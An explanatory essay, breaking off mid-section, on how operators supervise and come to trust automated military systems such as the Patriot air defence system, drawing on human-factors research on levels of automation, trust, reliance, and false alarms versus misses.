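# From Manual Control to Supervision: Operator Trust in Military AI Systems

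## What changes when an operator supervises a system instead of controlling it by hand?

In supervisory control, a computer does the moment-to-moment work while a person sets its goals, watches what it does and steps in when necessary. Its opposite is manual control, in which a person does most or all of the task and sees the results directly. Operators of power stations and chemical plants use supervisory control, as do airline pilots when the autopilot is flying. Armed forces have used it for decades, above all in air defence, where aircraft and missiles can arrive faster and in greater numbers than a crew can handle by hand.

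Much of the theory comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defence crews, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) trace the idea to his interest in spaceflight. Radio commands can take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so nobody on the ground can steer it in real time. Sheridan proposed dividing control between people on the ground and a computer on board. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, Sheridan (2020) divides the years from 1940 to 1985 into three phases. Engineers first worked on displays and controls, then modelled person and machine together, and finally turned to computers that help operators make decisions or carry them out.

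The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing people. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a National Research Council workshop, uses the comparison to describe what a computer does for its operator.

### Two control loops

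Control is a loop in which information about a situation leads to a decision, the decision leads to an action, and the action changes the situation. Under manual control, a person completes this loop. The crew of an anti-aircraft gun, for example, see the aircraft, judge where it is heading, turn the gun, fire, and watch the effect before firing again. They have first-hand evidence, though it may be poor.

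Under supervisory control, a computer closes the control loop. Sheridan's scheme, as Hawley and colleagues describe it, has two computers. A task computer directs the process, while a second computer passes the operator's commands to the task computer and gives the operator information and advice. The operator normally works only through this second computer and has no direct contact with the task computer or the process.

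The work becomes intermittent and mostly mental, while manual control is more continuous and depends on hand and eye. The operator also can no longer check everything. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that a complex, partly autonomous system has more going on than one person can follow, and that even a supervisor who had all the relevant information might be unable to take it in and weigh it.

### Air defence from guns to Patriot

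Air defence moved from manual control to supervision in a few decades. According to Hawley and colleagues, early gun crews found their targets by sight and sound and put up a "curtain of steel" in front of approaching aircraft. Their rule was to shoot at anything that threatened them or what they were guarding, and units hardly coordinated with one another. Early radar let crews detect aircraft further away and judge their direction better, but each unit still fought largely on its own.

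The long-range bomber changed air defense from the mid-1950s. It could carry weapons of mass destruction, so defenders had to destroy it far away, and the missiles that could do this cost too much to fire in large numbers. Defenders now had to choose which of many units should fire one missile, or at most two, at which aircraft, with friendly fighters in the same sky.

Between the late 1950s and the 1970s, the US Army introduced two computerized command systems, Missile Mentor and then Missile Minder, which gathered reports from scattered units over electronic links. Missile Minder also recommended which weapons to use against which threats, and its operators could let it generate the commands for an air battle automatically. The operator's job had become judging a machine's recommendations about aircraft that nobody in the room could see.

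The Patriot surface-to-air missile system put this decision logic into the weapon itself. The U.S. Army activated its first Patriot battalion in May 1982, according to the Washington think tank CSIS. The Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a manual for Patriot battalions, describes the system as the country's first fully automated, software-driven air defence artillery weapon. The computer that helps guide the missiles also identifies and ranks targets.

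### The same crew in two modes

A Patriot battery of that period had a radar, up to eight launchers with four missiles each, a power plant, a set of antenna masts and a truck-mounted shelter called the engagement control station. During an air battle, the shelter was the only equipment with people in it. An officer and an enlisted operator sat at two display consoles, and a third soldier handled communications. One console operator started and monitored engagements, while the other made sure the battery did not fire on friendly aircraft.

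The crew see much the same picture in both modes. The computer directs the radar's search of its sector and follows each object the radar finds as a "track". It sorts the tracks into friends (of several grades), unknowns and hostiles, although the crew can set identification to manual. It then lists the most threatening targets that the battery can engage. This list, the to-be-engaged queue, appears on both consoles.

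In semi-automatic mode, no missile launches until the operator orders it. The operator works through the queue, mostly in the computer's order, and presses a switch marked ENGAGE once for each target. Without further help from the operator, the launcher then runs through its countdown, the radar picks up the missile after launch, and the computer guides it to the target.

In automatic mode, the system works through the target queue itself, and if it cannot engage the first target immediately, it may take the next one. The operators mainly watch, but they can still choose and fire at a target themselves or halt an engagement that the computer has begun. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a memoir and critique by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, they can also abort a missile in flight. One way to do this is to shut off the radar's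 transmissions, which causes any missile in the air to destroy itself but also stops the battery from searching and tracking.

The modes differ more in what happens when the crew do nothing than in what the crew see. Suppose the computer has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a hostile missile. In semi-automatic mode, a crew with doubts can hold fire while they question the track and ask headquarters. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless someone notices the mistake and acts in time. The crew have the same evidence for catching the mistake in either mode: the data on the display, the aircraft's reply (if there is one) to an electronic request to identify itself, and whatever they know from outside the system.

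Holding off is dangerous when the target really is a ballistic missile. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) instructs units to engage ballistic missiles in automatic mode, because the operator has very little time to decide once the system has classified the target. Hawley agrees that these engagements are too complex and too fast for a person to take part in directly.

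Patriot's automatic mode is riskier around aircraft. Hawley recalls an engineer at Patriot's main contractor telling him that the mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system that the Army built to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there are no airliners. Patriot works lower down, in a crowded and ambiguous sky where the chance of mistaking one thing for another is much greater. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it directed units not to use automatic mode. Practice changed after crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2003 Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft.

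Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode has few "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence the logic of an engagement as it unfolds. A crew can let the computer run the engagement or stop it, but can do little in between.

### What the supervisor still has to do

Sheridan lists five functions that stay with people after a computer takes over the process: planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from experience. (A short essay by Sheridan, in *Automation*, adds a sixth, diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening.)

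Hawley and colleagues describe the skills that supervision requires using a distinction from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. Skill-based behaviour, such as typing a familiar command, needs no conscious control. Rule-based behaviour applies a known rule to a recognised situation. Knowledge-based behaviour is the reasoning people must do when no rule fits. Automation takes over most of the skill-based work and much of the rule-based work, so the operator's remaining work relies heavily on judgment.

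Planning means choosing how the system will reach its goals. In a Patriot battalion, the operations officer does much of the planning, for instance by assigning each radar the direction the greatest threat is likely to come from. The officer has to know the enemy, the terrain and the limits of the equipment.

Teaching means putting the plan into a form that the computer can carry out. Before a battle, Patriot crews and their battalion enter the assets to defend, the criteria for identifying targets, and the exact position and alignment of the radar and launchers. They also set the lowest angle at which the radar will search, after studying a map and looking at the terrain. If the angle is too high, the radar can miss low-flying aircraft, and if it is too low, the radar wastes effort on hillsides. Much of this work is data entry, some of it from paper forms that soldiers fill in at the equipment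 and carry to the shelter. Foreseeing the effects of these settings is harder, because a criterion can determine how the computer labels an aircraft hours after someone enters it. Hawley and colleagues argue that automation moves human error to this higher level, where mistakes can have larger consequences.

Monitoring means dividing attention among the displays and noticing when something is wrong. The operator must stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happens. Monitoring also takes expertise, because an operator who does not know what the system should be doing cannot tell when it is doing something else.

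Interventions can range from changing a setting to taking over by hand. Taking over requires the old manual skills and the judgment to know when to use them, and both can fade in operators who mostly watch.

Finally, learning means building a mental model of how the system turns inputs into results. The model must be good enough for operators to predict the system's behaviour in situations they have not encountered before.

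These functions repeat at different speeds. Operators monitor the system and make small adjustments continuously. An intervention usually leads to new instructions for the computer, and lessons from one operation take longer still to reach the plan for the next. Hawley and colleagues suggest training people in roughly that order over a career, with monitoring and intervening first and planning last. A junior operator therefore often supervises a system that other people have planned for and taught, and may not know which of their choices led to a label on the screen.

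Supervising a system is no simpler than controlling it by hand. In fiscal year 2017, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported on trials of new Patriot software. The system successfully engaged all five targets, but training still did not adequately prepare operators for complex engagements, a problem also found in three earlier rounds of tests.

### Levels and stages of automation

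*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, from doing everything by hand to leaving everything to a machine. Hawley and colleagues adapt their version from Sheridan's later work, and its levels run roughly as follows.

1. The operator does everything without help.
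2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the operator approves.
6. It carries out its recommendation unless the operator vetoes it within a limited time.
7. It acts, and then always informs the operator.
8. It acts, and informs the operator only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the operator only if its own program calls for that.
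10. It acts alone and takes no account of the operator.

A gun aimed by eye is at level 1 of this scale, and Missile Minder's recommendations are at level 4. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is close to level 5, although the operator may skip the target at the top of the queue and choose another. Its automatic mode is close to level 6, with a time limit that depends on how fast the target is approaching. The step from level 5 to level 6 has the largest consequences, because at level 6 the system proceeds if the operator does nothing.

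A single number can mislead, however, because a machine may do nearly all of one part of a task and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divide a task into four stages and let each have its own level. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Applied to air defence, the division looks like this:

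| Stage | Gun aimed by eye | Patriot, semi-automatic | Patriot, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Crew look and listen | Radar searches under computer direction | Same |
| Analysing it | Crew judge whether the aircraft is a threat | Computer tracks, identifies and ranks targets | Same |
| Choosing an action | Crew decide | Operator picks a target, usually in queue order | Computer picks; operator can override |
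| Carrying it out | Crew aim and fire | Operator presses a switch; computer controls launch and guidance | Computer controls launch and guidance |

When an operator switches Patriot to automatic, the computer, which already does the searching and sorting, also chooses the target and gives the order to fire.

People also move along the scale during a task. Sheridan distinguishes sharing control, where person and computer handle different parts of the job at the same time, from trading control, where one takes over from the other. A Patriot operator who switches to automatic mode for a ballistic missile is trading control and can take it back. Supervision can also be much simpler, as in Sheridan and Hennessy's example of a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the closing doors.

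### The supervisor who gives every order

Writers differ on what counts as supervision. Hawley uses the term only for systems that run by themselves while people watch and intervene, which he also calls on-the-loop control. He classes Patriot in semi-automatic mode as an in-the-loop system because a person makes the firing decision. Sheridan and Hennessy give a similar strict definition, in which the computer responds to new information with only blanket authorisation from its supervisor. Their broader definition covers a computer that condenses complex data into a finished display or expands a short command into detailed actions, and the computer's main job may be just to interpret information and give advice.

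The broader definition is more useful for questions of trust. A decision aid is a system that classifies, ranks or recommends, and leaves a person to accept or reject its output. The user may give every final order, but the machine has already done much of the information gathering and analysis, and some of the choosing. A Patriot operator who presses ENGAGE has seen only a symbol, a label and a place in a queue, not the target itself. An intelligence analyst who approves targets from a software-compiled list is in a similar position. Both can reject items, but to reject the mistaken ones they need some reason to doubt them, and much of their evidence comes from the aid itself.

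Hawley's distinction still matters, because an inattentive analyst with a veto lets actions go ahead that would not if they needed the analyst's signature. But in either role, an analyst cannot redo the aid's work item by item and still benefit from having it.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Everyday speech uses "trust" for several parts of this situation at once, and the research depends on keeping them apart.

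An aid's trustworthiness is how well it performs its task in the conditions of use, so it can change when those conditions change. Hawley considers Safeguard's automatic logic entirely appropriate for its mission at the edge of space, but logic adapted from it unsuitable for Patriot's use against ordinary aircraft.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a widely used review, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The individual here is the operator, and the agent may be a person or a machine. Trust does not arise if the operator has nothing at stake or does not need the aid.

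Reliance is the behaviour of acting on an aid's output, or leaving a task to it, instead of doing the task oneself. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. Lee and See note that operators may trust an automatic system and still not use it, because they have no time to engage it or because the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. Conversely, a Patriot crew under ballistic missile attack might trust automatic mode very little but still leave the firing to it, because they could not do the job fast enough themselves.

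Calibrated trust matches the aid's trustworthiness. Overtrust exceeds it and distrust falls short of it. An operator can therefore think well of an aid and still distrust it, for example by believing it is right 80 times in 100 when it is right 99 times. Sheridan and Hennessy observed in 1984 that operators act on the trustworthiness they perceive, regardless of how good the system is. Those who doubt a good system may spend their time checking it or take over the task themselves.

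Researchers describe errors in how operators rely on automation with two terms from a 1997 article by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on an aid when one should not, and disuse is rejecting it when one should rely on it. Overtrust often leads to misuse and distrust to disuse, but either error can occur without the matching attitude. For example, an overloaded crew can misuse a system that they do not much trust.

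Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid. An operator may follow wrong advice, as when a crew fire on a friendly aircraft because the computer has labelled it hostile, or may miss something the aid fails to flag, such as an attacker that never appears in the queue. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgment even when the algorithm is more reliable.

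An operator has situation awareness when they perceive what is in the environment, understand what it means and anticipate what comes next. Hawley and colleagues use this definition, which comes from the psychologist Mica Endsley. A Patriot operator with good situation awareness notices a new track, realises that it is probably a friendly aircraft on its way home, and foresees that the computer may be about to treat it as a target.

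Self-confidence is the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task by hand. Lee and See treat it as an influence on reliance separate from trust, because an operator who can choose compares the aid with doing the task themselves. They may use an aid they think is mediocre if they expect to do worse by hand, or keep the task despite thinking the aid is good because they think they are better.

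## Why does reliance come to depend on trust in the aid?

Supervisors cannot redo all of an aid's work, so they have to choose, without knowing whether its output is right, between accepting it and doing the task by hand. Their choice depends largely on how good they think the aid is.

### A rule for when to rely

Simple arithmetic shows what a sensible choice depends on. The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers.

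Suppose the aid is right with probability *a*, and the operator working by hand is right with probability *h*. Manual work costs *c* in time and effort. An error costs *L*, whoever makes it. An operator who relies on the aid pays only for its errors, so the expected cost of a case is (1 − *a*)*L*. An operator who works by hand pays for their own errors and for the work, which comes to (1 − *h*)*L* + *c*. Relying on the aid is cheaper when

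(1 − *a*)*L* < (1 − *h*)*L* + *c*

Dividing by *L* and rearranging gives the rule:

*a* > *h* − *c*/*L*

Suppose the operator is right 90 times in 100, so *h* = 0.90, and the burden of doing a case by hand is a twentieth of the harm from an error, so *c*/*L* = 0.05. The threshold is then 0.85. An aid that is right 87 times in 100 is worth using even though the operator is slightly more accurate, because the work it saves outweighs the extra errors.

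The threshold depends on the situation. If an error would be catastrophic, *c*/*L* is close to zero and the aid has to be about as good as the operator. If targets arrive too fast to handle manually, *h* drops sharply and the threshold drops with it. A crew who could correctly handle only 30 of 100 incoming missiles by hand should prefer an aid that handles 40. The same crew might be right not to use that aid for a slow aircraft, which they have time to identify themselves.

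### Acting on a belief about the aid

The operator does not know *a*, so they can only compare their belief about it with the threshold. If that belief is wrong, they may rely on the aid when they should not (misuse) or fail to rely on it when they should (disuse). The following examples show one case of each, with the threshold at 0.85 and all consequences measured in errors per 100 cases.

| | Misuse | Disuse |
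|---|---|---|
| True value of *a* | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Value the operator believes | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| What the operator does | Relies on the aid | Works by hand |
| Cost of that choice | 20 errors | 10 errors, plus work worth 5 more: 15 |
| Cost of the better choice | 15 (working by hand) | 5 (relying on the aid) |
| Loss | 5 | 10 |

Disuse does more harm than misuse in this example because 0.95 is further from the threshold than 0.80 is. With some other numbers, misuse would do more harm. An operator's mistake about the aid's reliability, whatever its size, matters only if it leads to the wrong decision about whether to rely on the aid. Someone who believes that an aid is right 99 times in 100, when it is right 90 times, overtrusts it but loses nothing under this rule, because relying on it is the right choice either way.

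The aid's real trustworthiness therefore affects the choice only through what the operator perceives. A software update that raised *a* from 0.80 to 0.95 would not change operators' reliance until they noticed the improvement, or heard about it and believed it. Perceptions can also change while the aid stays the same. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people responded more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this effect.

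The rule treats all errors as equally serious, although missing an attacker and shooting down a friend are very different mistakes. It also assumes that the aid is equally reliable in every case and that operators must either accept its output or redo the work. In practice, operators can also glance at the raw data or ask headquarters about a doubtful track. These partial checks make reliance less dependent on trust, but operators who cannot check everything still have to decide which cases to check, and they will probably check less often when they trust the aid.

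### What trust rests on

Lee and See think that theories of trust as rational calculation are useful for working out how much trust would be appropriate, but probably overstate how much calculating people do. They borrow a sequence from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, so it comes between what the operator believes about the aid and what they intend to do with it. Lee and See write that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance", because workload, perceived risk and self-confidence also help to form the intention, and a mistake in setting up the equipment can stop the operator from carrying it out.

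The beliefs behind trust concern the aid's performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the aid does, including how reliable it has been. Process is how the aid works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. For a Patriot crew, performance would include how often the computer has labelled tracks correctly, process would include the criteria it uses to label them, and purpose would include whether its automatic logic was meant for airspace that contains friendly aircraft.

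Operators also base one kind of belief on another. They can take a long run of correct labels as evidence that the criteria are sound, and if they understand the criteria, they can estimate how well the aid will do in a place where nobody has tried it. Lee and See argue that trust tends to be fragile when it has only one basis and can be quite stable when it has several. A crew who know only that the system has worked well so far have little other basis for trusting it when conditions change.

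Trust can also form before an operator has any experience of a system's performance. In one experiment, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of trust on that basis alone. Soldiers issued with a new aid have often been told what it is for but have not yet used it.

People may judge this information by reasoning about the evidence or by relying on categories, for instance by assuming that a system is good because it comes from a respected maker. They also react emotionally when the aid does something unexpected, and Lee and See think that feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse. They quote a boiler operator, interviewed by Shoshana Zuboff for a 1988 book on computerised workplaces, who used to judge the fire by its colour and the boiler by its sound. "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells", the operator said.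 Supervisory control removes many such cues, so the operator's impression of the system depends heavily on the display.

Trust can also be too coarse. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and "specificity" for how closely it attaches to a particular function, mode or moment. A Patriot operator whose trust had low specificity would trust the system equally in every setting, although its automatic mode is much better suited to ballistic missiles than to crowded airspace. That level of trust could be correct on average and still lead to misuse in crowded airspace and disuse against ballistic missiles.

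### Experiments in a simulated dairy

Much of the early evidence that trust affects reliance comes from experiments with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray reported two of these in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). Jieun Lee replicated their work in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), a doctoral thesis from the University of Tsukuba. The replication also appeared as a journal article in 2021.

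In the simulation, raw milk flows into a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as finished product. Hotter milk is burnt and wasted, while cooler milk returns to the vat. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without letting the vat run dry. They can type in the pump's flow rates or set it to automatic, and can switch between the two at any time. The share of time they leave the pump on automatic therefore directly measures their reliance.

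The experimenters made the pump unreliable in some sessions. It could deliver the flow that the operator or the automatic controller requested, 10% more, or an amount that varied at random. The flow rate display could be accurate or wrong in the same ways. After each run, operators rated the pump on several scales, including how much they trusted it.

Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. When operators distrusted the automation, they preferred to do the job by hand, and the more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even a fault that had no effect on the plant's output. Distrust of one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to a separate automatic component in the same plant.

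These results fit the argument well, but they came from only six people, all male engineering students, according to Jieun Lee. The Tsukuba replication recruited twelve male students and analysed nine, after three let the plant crash. It found a weaker link between trust and use, with a correlation of 0.31 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). That figure comes from 324 runs by the nine students, three of whom always ran the pump by hand and three of whom always left it on automatic. Much of the correlation could therefore reflect lasting differences between people rather than changes in their behaviour as their trust changed. In a later experiment with twelve engineering students, of whom Lee analysed ten, the correlation was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

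Reliance varied widely between experiments. Muir and Moray's operators left the pump on automatic about 12% of the time, compared with 64% in the replication and 27% in the later Tsukuba experiment. Lee suggests that people have become more used to automation since the 1980s, and that the difficulty of manual control may have reduced the students' confidence. Familiarity cannot fully explain the variation, since the two Tsukuba groups also differed, though both were students of the same period.

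One Tsukuba result supports the idea that operators respond to what they perceive. In the replication, average trust in the pump was 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly wrong one, while the pump's accuracy had no significant effect on overall trust. The same pattern appeared in the later experiment. Operators could see the pump only through its display, and several could not tell whether the fault was in the pump or the display.

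The studies disagree about which belief best predicts trust. Muir and Moray's operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. The researchers had also expected trust to develop as it does between people, starting with predictability (whether one can foresee the pump's behaviour from moment to moment), then dependability (whether one can count on it to do its job), and finally faith that it will cope with future situations. They found the reverse order, with faith as the best predictor at the start. In the Japanese replication, dependability was the best predictor at every stage. In the later experiment, it was the best predictor at every stage except the end of training, when faith was the better predictor.

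Neither order is firmly established. Each stage of the replication had only nine ratings to analyse, and people who rated the pump highly on one scale usually rated it highly on the others. Operators rated dependability by saying how far they could "count on the pump to do its job", which is nearly the same as saying how far they trusted it.

Experiments with other set-ups also link trust to reliance. In a simulated airport security check, Stephanie Drzakowski let 253 undergraduates choose whether to use an automatic screener to find weapons in X-ray images of luggage, and found that trust in the screener increased its use. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, in *The dynamics of trust*, returned to simulated process control and compared machines with people as partners. Some participants could hand a pump over to an automatic controller, while others believed they were handing it to another operator,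 although the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust predicted delegation in both groups, but more strongly for the machine. One possible reason is that people feel solely responsible when their partner is a computer.

### How trust falls and recovers

Trust changes as an operator gains experience. In 1992, John Lee (later co-author of Lee and See's review) and Moray tracked this change from trial to trial in another pasteurisation experiment, which *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each of which they could set to automatic or manual. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a 10-point scale after each trial. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and fell steeply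 after each fault.

Lee and Moray summarised the changes in an equation, which Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, set out as follows, with *e* here for random noise:

*T*(*t*) = φ₁*T*(*t*−1) + *A*₁*P*(*t*) + *A*₁φ₂*P*(*t*−1) + *A*₂*F*(*t*) + *A*₂φ₃*F*(*t*−1) + *e*(*t*)

*T*(*t*) is trust after trial *t*. *P* is the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input, and *F* records whether a fault occurred. *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the weights of performance and faults, and the three φ terms set how much the previous trial counts. So trust after a trial depends on trust after the previous trial, the plant's performance in both trials, and whether either had a fault.

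The first term makes recovery slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault lowers an operator's trust by three points and that φ₁ is 0.8, so four-fifths of any change carries over to the next trial. If nothing else goes wrong and the fault has no further direct effect, trust is still down 2.4 points after one trial, 1.9 after two and about one after five. A fault that also spoils the milk lowers trust further, because it also lowers *P*. Lee and See describe the same pattern as exponential, with an effect that is largest at first and fades over time. They add that when a fault persists, trust keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

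Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation treats trust as a simple weighted sum without justification, and that it is hard to apply outside the original experiment because performance and faults would have to be redefined for each system. The equation also weights all faults of the same kind equally, whatever else happened in the trial.

Yang and colleagues tested what else affects trust in an aid. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and then asked them, in 40 trials, which of two pictures they had seen. In each trial, participants chose unaided, received a recommendation from an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid. Wrong recommendations lowered trust more than right ones raised it. The drop was larger when the participant's final answer was also wrong, and the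 rise was larger when the participant's first choice had been wrong.

It can be rational for failures to affect trust more than successes do. Someone who has seen an aid succeed in nine cases out of ten, and who estimates its reliability from the share of successes, will raise that estimate from 90% to 91% after another success but lower it to 82% after a failure. The effect of the final outcome is harder to defend, because the aid's advice was equally wrong whether or not the person escaped the consequences. Two operators can therefore see the same aid make the same errors and form different beliefs about it.

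### Trust against self-confidence

Under the reliance rule, the operator compares the aid with themselves, so they need a belief about *h* as well as about *a*. The belief about *h* is self-confidence, and it can also be wrong. Lee and See mention a study in which people had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated system whose performance was identical to theirs.

John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, studied trust and self-confidence together in four experiments with the pasteurisation plant. In the second experiment, a time-series model that combined both beliefs with each operator's individual bias explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in use of the three automatic controllers. In the third, a model of the same kind still described operators' behaviour under different faults, and the individual biases matched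 operators' general attitudes to automation. In the fourth, operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, which agrees with Muir and Moray's result.

Those percentages are high for a study of human behaviour, but they describe the whole model, so they do not show how much trust contributes by itself. They also measure how well the model fits choices that operators had already made. Operators formed their trust while using the plant, so part of the relationship may come from use affecting trust.

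A later model by Gao and Lee, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also review, explicitly compares trust with self-confidence. At each step, trust moves a fraction of the way towards the operator's latest belief about the automation's capability, and self-confidence moves in the same way towards their latest belief about their own capability. The operator's preference for automatic control is trust minus self-confidence. This is close to the reliance rule, with trust in place of *a* and self-confidence in place of *h*, but the rule also includes the burden of manual work. An operator who follows the rule will therefore sometimes use an aid they consider slightly worse than themselves.

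Errors in a car navigation system reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The later Tsukuba experiment gives weaker evidence that people rely less on an aid when they are confident of doing the task themselves. Jieun Lee sorted 90 sessions by whether the student's trust in the pump was higher or lower than their self-confidence in running it. Students left the pump on automatic for 31% of the time when trust was higher and 25% when self-confidence was higher, a small difference.

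### An aid that nobody uses

Lee and Moray found that trust did not recover fully after the automation became reliable again. Their equation does not obviously explain this, since it implies that the loss from an old fault should eventually fade to nothing if there are no new faults and output is normal. Lee and See suggest that part of the explanation may be whether the operator is using the automation, which the equation does not include.

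An operator who distrusts an automatic pump switches it to manual. They then can't watch the automatic controller work, so they get no evidence that the fault has gone. Their trust stays low and they have no reason to switch back, so distrust can outlast its cause indefinitely. Under the reliance rule, an operator who believes that *a* is 0.80 when it has risen to 0.95 will keep losing the equivalent of 10 errors in every 100 cases, and they will not learn this from experience.

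Small differences at the beginning can therefore grow. Lee and See describe two operators who differ only slightly in their initial trust. One engages the automation, sees it work and comes to trust it more. The other starts with manual control and never sees it work. Eventually they judge the same machine very differently, and each has some experience to support their choice. Early failures are especially damaging for this reason. Automation that starts out unreliable and then improves earns less trust than automation that starts well and declines.

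Studies of automated driving that Jieun Lee cites are consistent with this explanation. In some, trust recovered fully after a failure as people gained more experience with the system. In one, a rare request for the driver to take over lowered trust only briefly, and trust then continued to rise as the car drove without errors.

The strength of the trap depends on what the aid does. If an aid gathers information or points out possible targets, an operator can watch it without relying on it and compare its suggestions with the raw data. An operator can't do this with the automatic controller of a pump. A Patriot crew in semi-automatic mode can see how the computer labels and ranks tracks before acting on its recommendations, but they learn from this only if they later find out what the tracks really were.

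Operators who distrust an aid lack evidence of its successes, but overtrust also limits what operators learn about an aid. They monitor trusted automation less, so they may miss its occasional faults, and Lee and See note that their trust can keep growing as a result.

### How far can a student stand for a soldier?

The plant experiments isolate the choice between a person and a machine, and they let researchers change the machine's reliability at will. Lee and See cite field studies of autopilots, ship navigation systems and industrial plants as evidence that trust also matters outside the laboratory. It is reasonable to expect that soldiers, too, rely more on aids they trust and compare an aid with their own ability. But it would be rash to apply any of the experiments' percentages to a missile crew, because the share of time spent on automatic control differed fivefold between two groups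 of students running versions of the same plant.

Training and experience may also change the result. In one comparison that Lee and See report, students had more self-confidence than pilots, trusted the automation less and were less inclined to give it tasks. The researcher attributed this to the pilots' greater familiarity with automation. If trained soldiers resemble the pilots, experiments on students will overstate disuse and understate misuse in military work. Pak and Rovira (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, studied young adults, military personnel and older adults, and stress the need for experiments that represent the people and technology in question. They worry that findings from earlier research may not carry over to consumer products, but the same caution applies in the other direction.

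The stakes also differ. A soldier may die or kill someone by mistake, while the Tsukuba students knew that nobody could get hurt and received no bonus or penalty for their performance. Lee and See's definition of trust requires the person to be vulnerable, so some of what these students reported may have been just an opinion of the pump rather than trust.

Students in the plant also saw their score and could learn from each run whether their choice had worked. A crew that fires at a track beyond the horizon may wait days to learn what it was, and an analyst who rejects a target may never find out whether the aid was right. With so little feedback on performance, soldiers probably have to rely more on what they know of an aid's process and purpose, and on what their instructors and comrades say about it. They also face an enemy who wants to deceive the system. Lee and See cite evidence that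 sabotage affects trust differently from an ordinary hardware or software failure, so a pump that breaks down at random cannot reproduce its effect.

Finally, the students could switch between manual and automatic whenever they liked, whereas doctrine, a commander or the speed of an attack often determines which mode soldiers use. Their trust then has less influence on the choice of mode and more on how they supervise it. A Patriot crew ordered to use automatic mode cannot switch it off if they distrust it, but they can watch the tracks more closely and be quicker to halt an engagement.

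## How do an aid's reliability and its kinds of error change what operators do?

An operator who knows that an aid is "90% accurate" still does not know how to respond to it, because the figure combines false alarms and misses, which call for different precautions, and leaves out how common real threats are. The reliance rule used a single number for the aid's reliability, which may be enough for deciding whether to hand over a whole task. An operator who works beside a warning system also has to decide how much to trust each warning and how much to trust the absence of one.

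### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a warning about something harmless, as when an air defence computer labels a friendly aircraft hostile. A miss is a failure to warn about a real threat. Because the evidence is uncertain, designers must choose how much of it the aid needs before it gives a warning. A lower threshold catches more threats but produces more false alarms. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, studied the effects of this threshold with an aid that looked for military targets in a drone simulator.

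In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, gave separate names to two ways operators respond to an aid. Compliance means acting when the aid gives a warning, and reliance, in Meyer's narrow sense, means holding back when it gives none, on the assumption that all is well. Reliance in the broad sense covers both. In Meyer's account, false alarms make people slow to act on warnings, while misses make them stop taking the lack of a warning to mean that all is well and start watching for themselves.

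Complying with a false alarm wastes a few seconds in many laboratory tasks, but in air defence it can kill a friendly crew. Hawley and colleagues attribute Patriot's friendly-fire engagements in the two Gulf wars to tracks the system had misclassified.

### A warning that is right one time in six

A hypothetical aid classifies 10,000 tracks, of which 100 are hostile. It flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 5% of the friendly ones.

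| | Hostile | Friendly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid warns | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Aid is silent | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
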